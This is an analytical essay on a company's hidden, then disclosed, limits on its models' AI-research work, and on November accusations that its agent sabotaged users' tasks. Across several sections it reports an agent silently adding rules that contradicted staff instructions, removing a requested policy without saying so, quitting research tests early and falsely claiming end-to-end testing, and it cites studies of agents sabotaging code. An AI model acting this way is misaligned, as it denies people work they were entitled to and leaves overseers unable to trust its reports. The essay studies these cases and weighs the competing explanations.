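Anthropic had different reasons for limiting this work and for hiding the limits. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reproduces Anthropic's explanation for the limits, which was that it feared speeding up AI development as a whole, and in particular helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Anthropic also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it wanted to protect the US and its allies' lead in AI chips. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models.

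Anthropic gave its reason for the secrecy after the backlash, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. It said that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, which takes time. It said invisible safeguards can have a narrower target, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives (harmless requests caught by mistake).

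The argument for silent limits has some merit. A rival who sees every block can reword a request until one gets through, and learn where the boundary lies. If the limit is silent, the rival has to test whether each answer is any good. A safeguard that is hard to probe also doesn't need a wide margin to catch reworded requests.

When Anthropic made the limits visible, it warned that users might see more false positives. In its revised *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic acknowledges that it put robustness and coverage first and still had to make its detection more precise. Visible safeguards can also interrupt a lot of work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks, Fable 5 handed over to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of attempts. It scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5. Some of those tasks may have involved risky security work, so the handovers were not necessarily all false positives.

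The main objection to secrecy is that honest users can't tell a limit from a fault. A graduate student whose training code keeps failing might spend a week looking for her own mistake, or conclude that a sound method doesn't work. If the safeguard had caught her request by accident, she would not have known to report it, and Anthropic would have missed a complaint that could have shown where its detection was wrong. Users also had no way to check Anthropic's claim that there were very few false positives.

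The secrecy may also have worked less well against its intended targets than against ordinary users. A well-funded rival that had read the system card could have run the same request through another company's model and compared the answers. The student was less likely to have read the card and had no reason to make the comparison.

A company can keep its detection method secret and still tell each user when a request has triggered it. This gives a rival some help in finding the boundary, but honest users are much better off being told than having to wonder whether a limit was applied.

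Hidden limits also cast doubt on answers they did not affect, because without a notice users could not tell whether the limits had caused a bad answer. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 3 in every 10,000 requests. If ordinary errors spoiled 5% of answers, an invented figure, those 10,000 requests would produce about 500 ordinary bad answers and at most 3 due to the limits. The chance that the limits had caused a random user's bad answer would then be less than 1%. It would be far higher for someone building a system to train language models, because Anthropic expected the effects to fall on fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

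### Refusals, visible limits and silent changes

What a user can learn from a restriction depends on how the system applies it.

| What the system does | What the user learns | What she can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses and gives the reason | A rule stopped the request | Use another tool or challenge the decision |
| Answers with a weaker model and names it | The answer is not the stronger model's work | Check it more carefully, or go elsewhere |
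| Weakens the answer silently | Nothing, unless she finds the fault | Look for a cause, probably in the wrong place |

After the June revision, flagged requests to Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps went to Opus 4.8, and users saw which model had answered. Developers who connected their own software to Claude got a refusal by default, along with the category of reason, but could choose to have Opus 4.8 answer instead.

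A named fallback is less frustrating than a refusal, and it also lets the user judge each model accurately. If Opus 4.8 makes a mistake in a user's chip design, she won't blame Fable 5. When the limits were hidden, she would have blamed Fable 5, and might then have trusted it too little on work that the limits didn't cover.

Anthropic said of the new notices, "You will see this every time it happens." Users can't confirm that the company is keeping this promise, and they know it once chose to show no notice.

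### Later limits

Anthropic kept using broad safeguards in its later models. In the card for Fable 5.1, it wrote that it had chosen a wider safety margin on cybersecurity while it improved its detection. With a wider margin, the safeguards catch more harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, describes a similar margin as temporary while the company works to reduce false positives.

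Anthropic limited AI research differently in Fable 5.2, released on 9 November (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Pearl's *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (2026) quotes the spokesperson, Edwin Wee Arbus, as saying that the company had limited some AI research skills during training. His example was work on kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on AI chips. As a result, he said, Fable 5.2 was about as capable in this area as Opus 5.5.

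That comparison suggests Anthropic held back an improvement rather than removing an ability customers already had. According to its card, Opus 5.5 was at least as good at AI research and development as Mythos 5.1, the best model of the previous generation. But a developer who finds Fable 5.2 better than Opus 5.5 at most things will probably expect it to be better at kernels too, and may think the shortfall is a fault.

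This kind of limit is hard to place in the table. Anthropic disclosed it, but no notice can appear beside an affected answer, because the model is less skilled and no system detects the request and steps in. If Arbus's description is right, the limit is at least the same for everyone, so developers can measure it with test problems and plan around it. That would have been difficult in June, when the model's ability depended on how a hidden system had classified the request.

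### The accusations in November

On 24 November, Pietro Schirano, a startup founder who says he once worked for Anthropic on contract, wrote on X that Claude models used for machine learning research would "try to sabotage the work at every stage". He had built a tool, "DoNotSabotage", to send such work to other companies' models. Many Reddit users reported similar experiences, and some thought Anthropic was trying to hold back competitors. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) notes that the complaints covered several kinds of use.

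The most detailed accusation came from Jake Kozloski, founder and chief executive of Keeper, a matchmaking company that was building racial and IQ filters into its product. He wrote that an examination of Claude's work had found that it "silently added rules to ignore users' explicit skin-tone preferences", and he accused it of intentionally sabotaging a model that estimated IQ. He posted logs in which, as Pearl describes them, the agent seems to have made up a rule that contradicted what Keeper's staff had asked for. It also seems to have agreed to add the policy on race, then later removed it without reporting the removal.

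Many people were more disturbed by the product than by the alleged sabotage. Their objection may be a good reason for an assistant to refuse the work, but not to accept it and quietly do something else. If Kozloski's account is accurate, Claude chose the least informative option in the table when it could have refused openly.

Arbus replied for Anthropic on 27 November that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work." He accepted that Claude made mistakes and that other AI agents might find them. He thought some of the reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it makes for itself during long tasks. He advised users to ask Claude to review and remove such rules, and said the company was working on the problem. This was a general explanation, and Arbus did not confirm that it applied to Keeper.

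He also complained that screenshots of the outdated Fable 5 card were circulating. iClarified's *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* (2026) likewise reports that Anthropic says it removed the hidden safeguards in June. The screenshots were real evidence of a policy, but Anthropic had withdrawn that policy more than five months earlier.

A statement that Claude was not *trained* to sabotage work would not by itself rule out a repeat of June, because altering a prompt or steering a model happens after training, while the model is running. But two days earlier, Arbus had told Schirano that Anthropic does not degrade answers about AI research "at serving time", meaning when the model responds to a user. Together the two statements deny deliberate interference both during and after training, though no outsider has confirmed either statement.

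### Error, overcaution or intent

If Keeper's software does ignore the preferences that some members entered, the agent might have lost track of an instruction in a long session. It might have written itself a rule against using race and kept following it after the staff overruled it. It might have judged the request wrong and worked against it while appearing to cooperate, or Anthropic might have arranged for it to do so. The faulty code could be identical in all four cases.

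Anthropic's denial mainly addresses the last of these. A model can undermine a task without anyone having trained it to. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes experimental scenarios in which leading models, acting as agents, sabotaged code. These experiments don't show how often this happens to customers, but they mean that nobody can dismiss the possibility.

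Overcaution also explains only part of Kozloski's account, since it could be why the agent removed the policy but not why it didn't mention the removal. The omission doesn't prove intent, because misreporting was a common failure in the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied. Still, Keeper would have been equally misled whether the agent left out the change deliberately or by mistake.

Another possible explanation is that Claude sometimes gives up. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) cites Anthropic's system card, which reports that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. A researcher whose agent stops early could easily suspect that someone had told it to. Anthropic's tests may be harder or more unusual than ordinary research, so the rate in real use could be much lower.

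The June episode gave users good reason to be more suspicious, but it should not count equally for every complaint. Schirano was working on machine learning research, close to what Anthropic had secretly limited in June and openly limited in November. Keeper's case involved a dating app, which has little to do with that research, so suspecting Anthropic there means supposing a second hidden policy on a different subject. There is no direct evidence of one, and it is more plausible that the model itself resisted the request.

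These explanations make different predictions. If Claude was overcautious, the rule should appear in its working notes before the fault appears in the code, and deleting the rule should fix the fault. If training limited Claude, it should perform worse on the restricted skills no matter who asks. If someone is degrading answers as Claude responds, it should do worse on a request that mentions a competing AI system than on an equally difficult one that doesn't. Testing these predictions would take many repeated attempts.

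### Why a confession proves little

Schirano wrote that Claude would admit to "a mistake" but not explain it. Users commonly question an agent this way, and the answers can look like confessions. But as Drew Breunig, founder of the company Cmpnd, pointed out, "asking a model doesn't prove anything", because it will nearly always apologise, even when it made a good choice (quoted in Barlark's *Anthropic Insists Claude Is Not Sabotaging Work, Merely Enforcing Its Own Rules*, 2026, a commentary written by an AI model).

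Suppose a model would apologise in 95% of cases where it had acted deliberately and 90% of cases where it had made a mistake. These figures are invented, but they fit Breunig's description. A user who thought there was a 10% chance of sabotage should raise her estimate to only 10.5% after an apology. She would also learn little from a denial if the model denied sabotage in nearly every case.

Anthropic's own testing gives further reason for caution. The Fable 5 card lists a false statement by the model that it had tested its work from end to end. When Anthropic interviewed Mythos 5 about the model's circumstances, its answers repeatedly included requests to check them against evidence of its internal states.

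An audit by another AI model is somewhat better, because the auditor can compare the code with the instructions. Pearl doesn't say who or what examined Claude's work for Keeper, but Arbus's remark about other agents suggests that some of the complaints relied on such audits. An auditor could establish that a rule exists, that nobody asked for it and that the agent never mentioned it. It can't determine the agent's motive from the code. Like the first model, it may tend to find what the user asks it to look for.

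Publicity makes the problem of false reports worse. Suppose 1,000 developers ask a model to look for sabotage in code that contains only ordinary mistakes, and it wrongly reports sabotage 2% of the time. Twenty developers would receive an alarming report, and they would be the most likely to post about it. Readers would see many independent findings of sabotage, although none had taken place.

A fairer audit would hide which model wrote the code. An auditor could compare Claude's work with another model's attempt at the same task and list every departure from the instructions in each. If the auditor found as many in both, the case against Claude in particular would be weak.

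For Keeper, an outsider could use the instructions, the full session logs and the code's change history to check whether Claude added the rule and whether it told anyone. Those records might not show why it acted as it did. Anthropic can look for evidence of the reason inside the model, which its customers cannot do. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic reported that such analyses suggested the model knew that some of its reckless actions were out of bounds as it took them. Breunig said that Anthropic had lost the trust of people working at the cutting edge of AI. If he is right, they may not accept a similar analysis of the November cases unless someone outside the company can check it.
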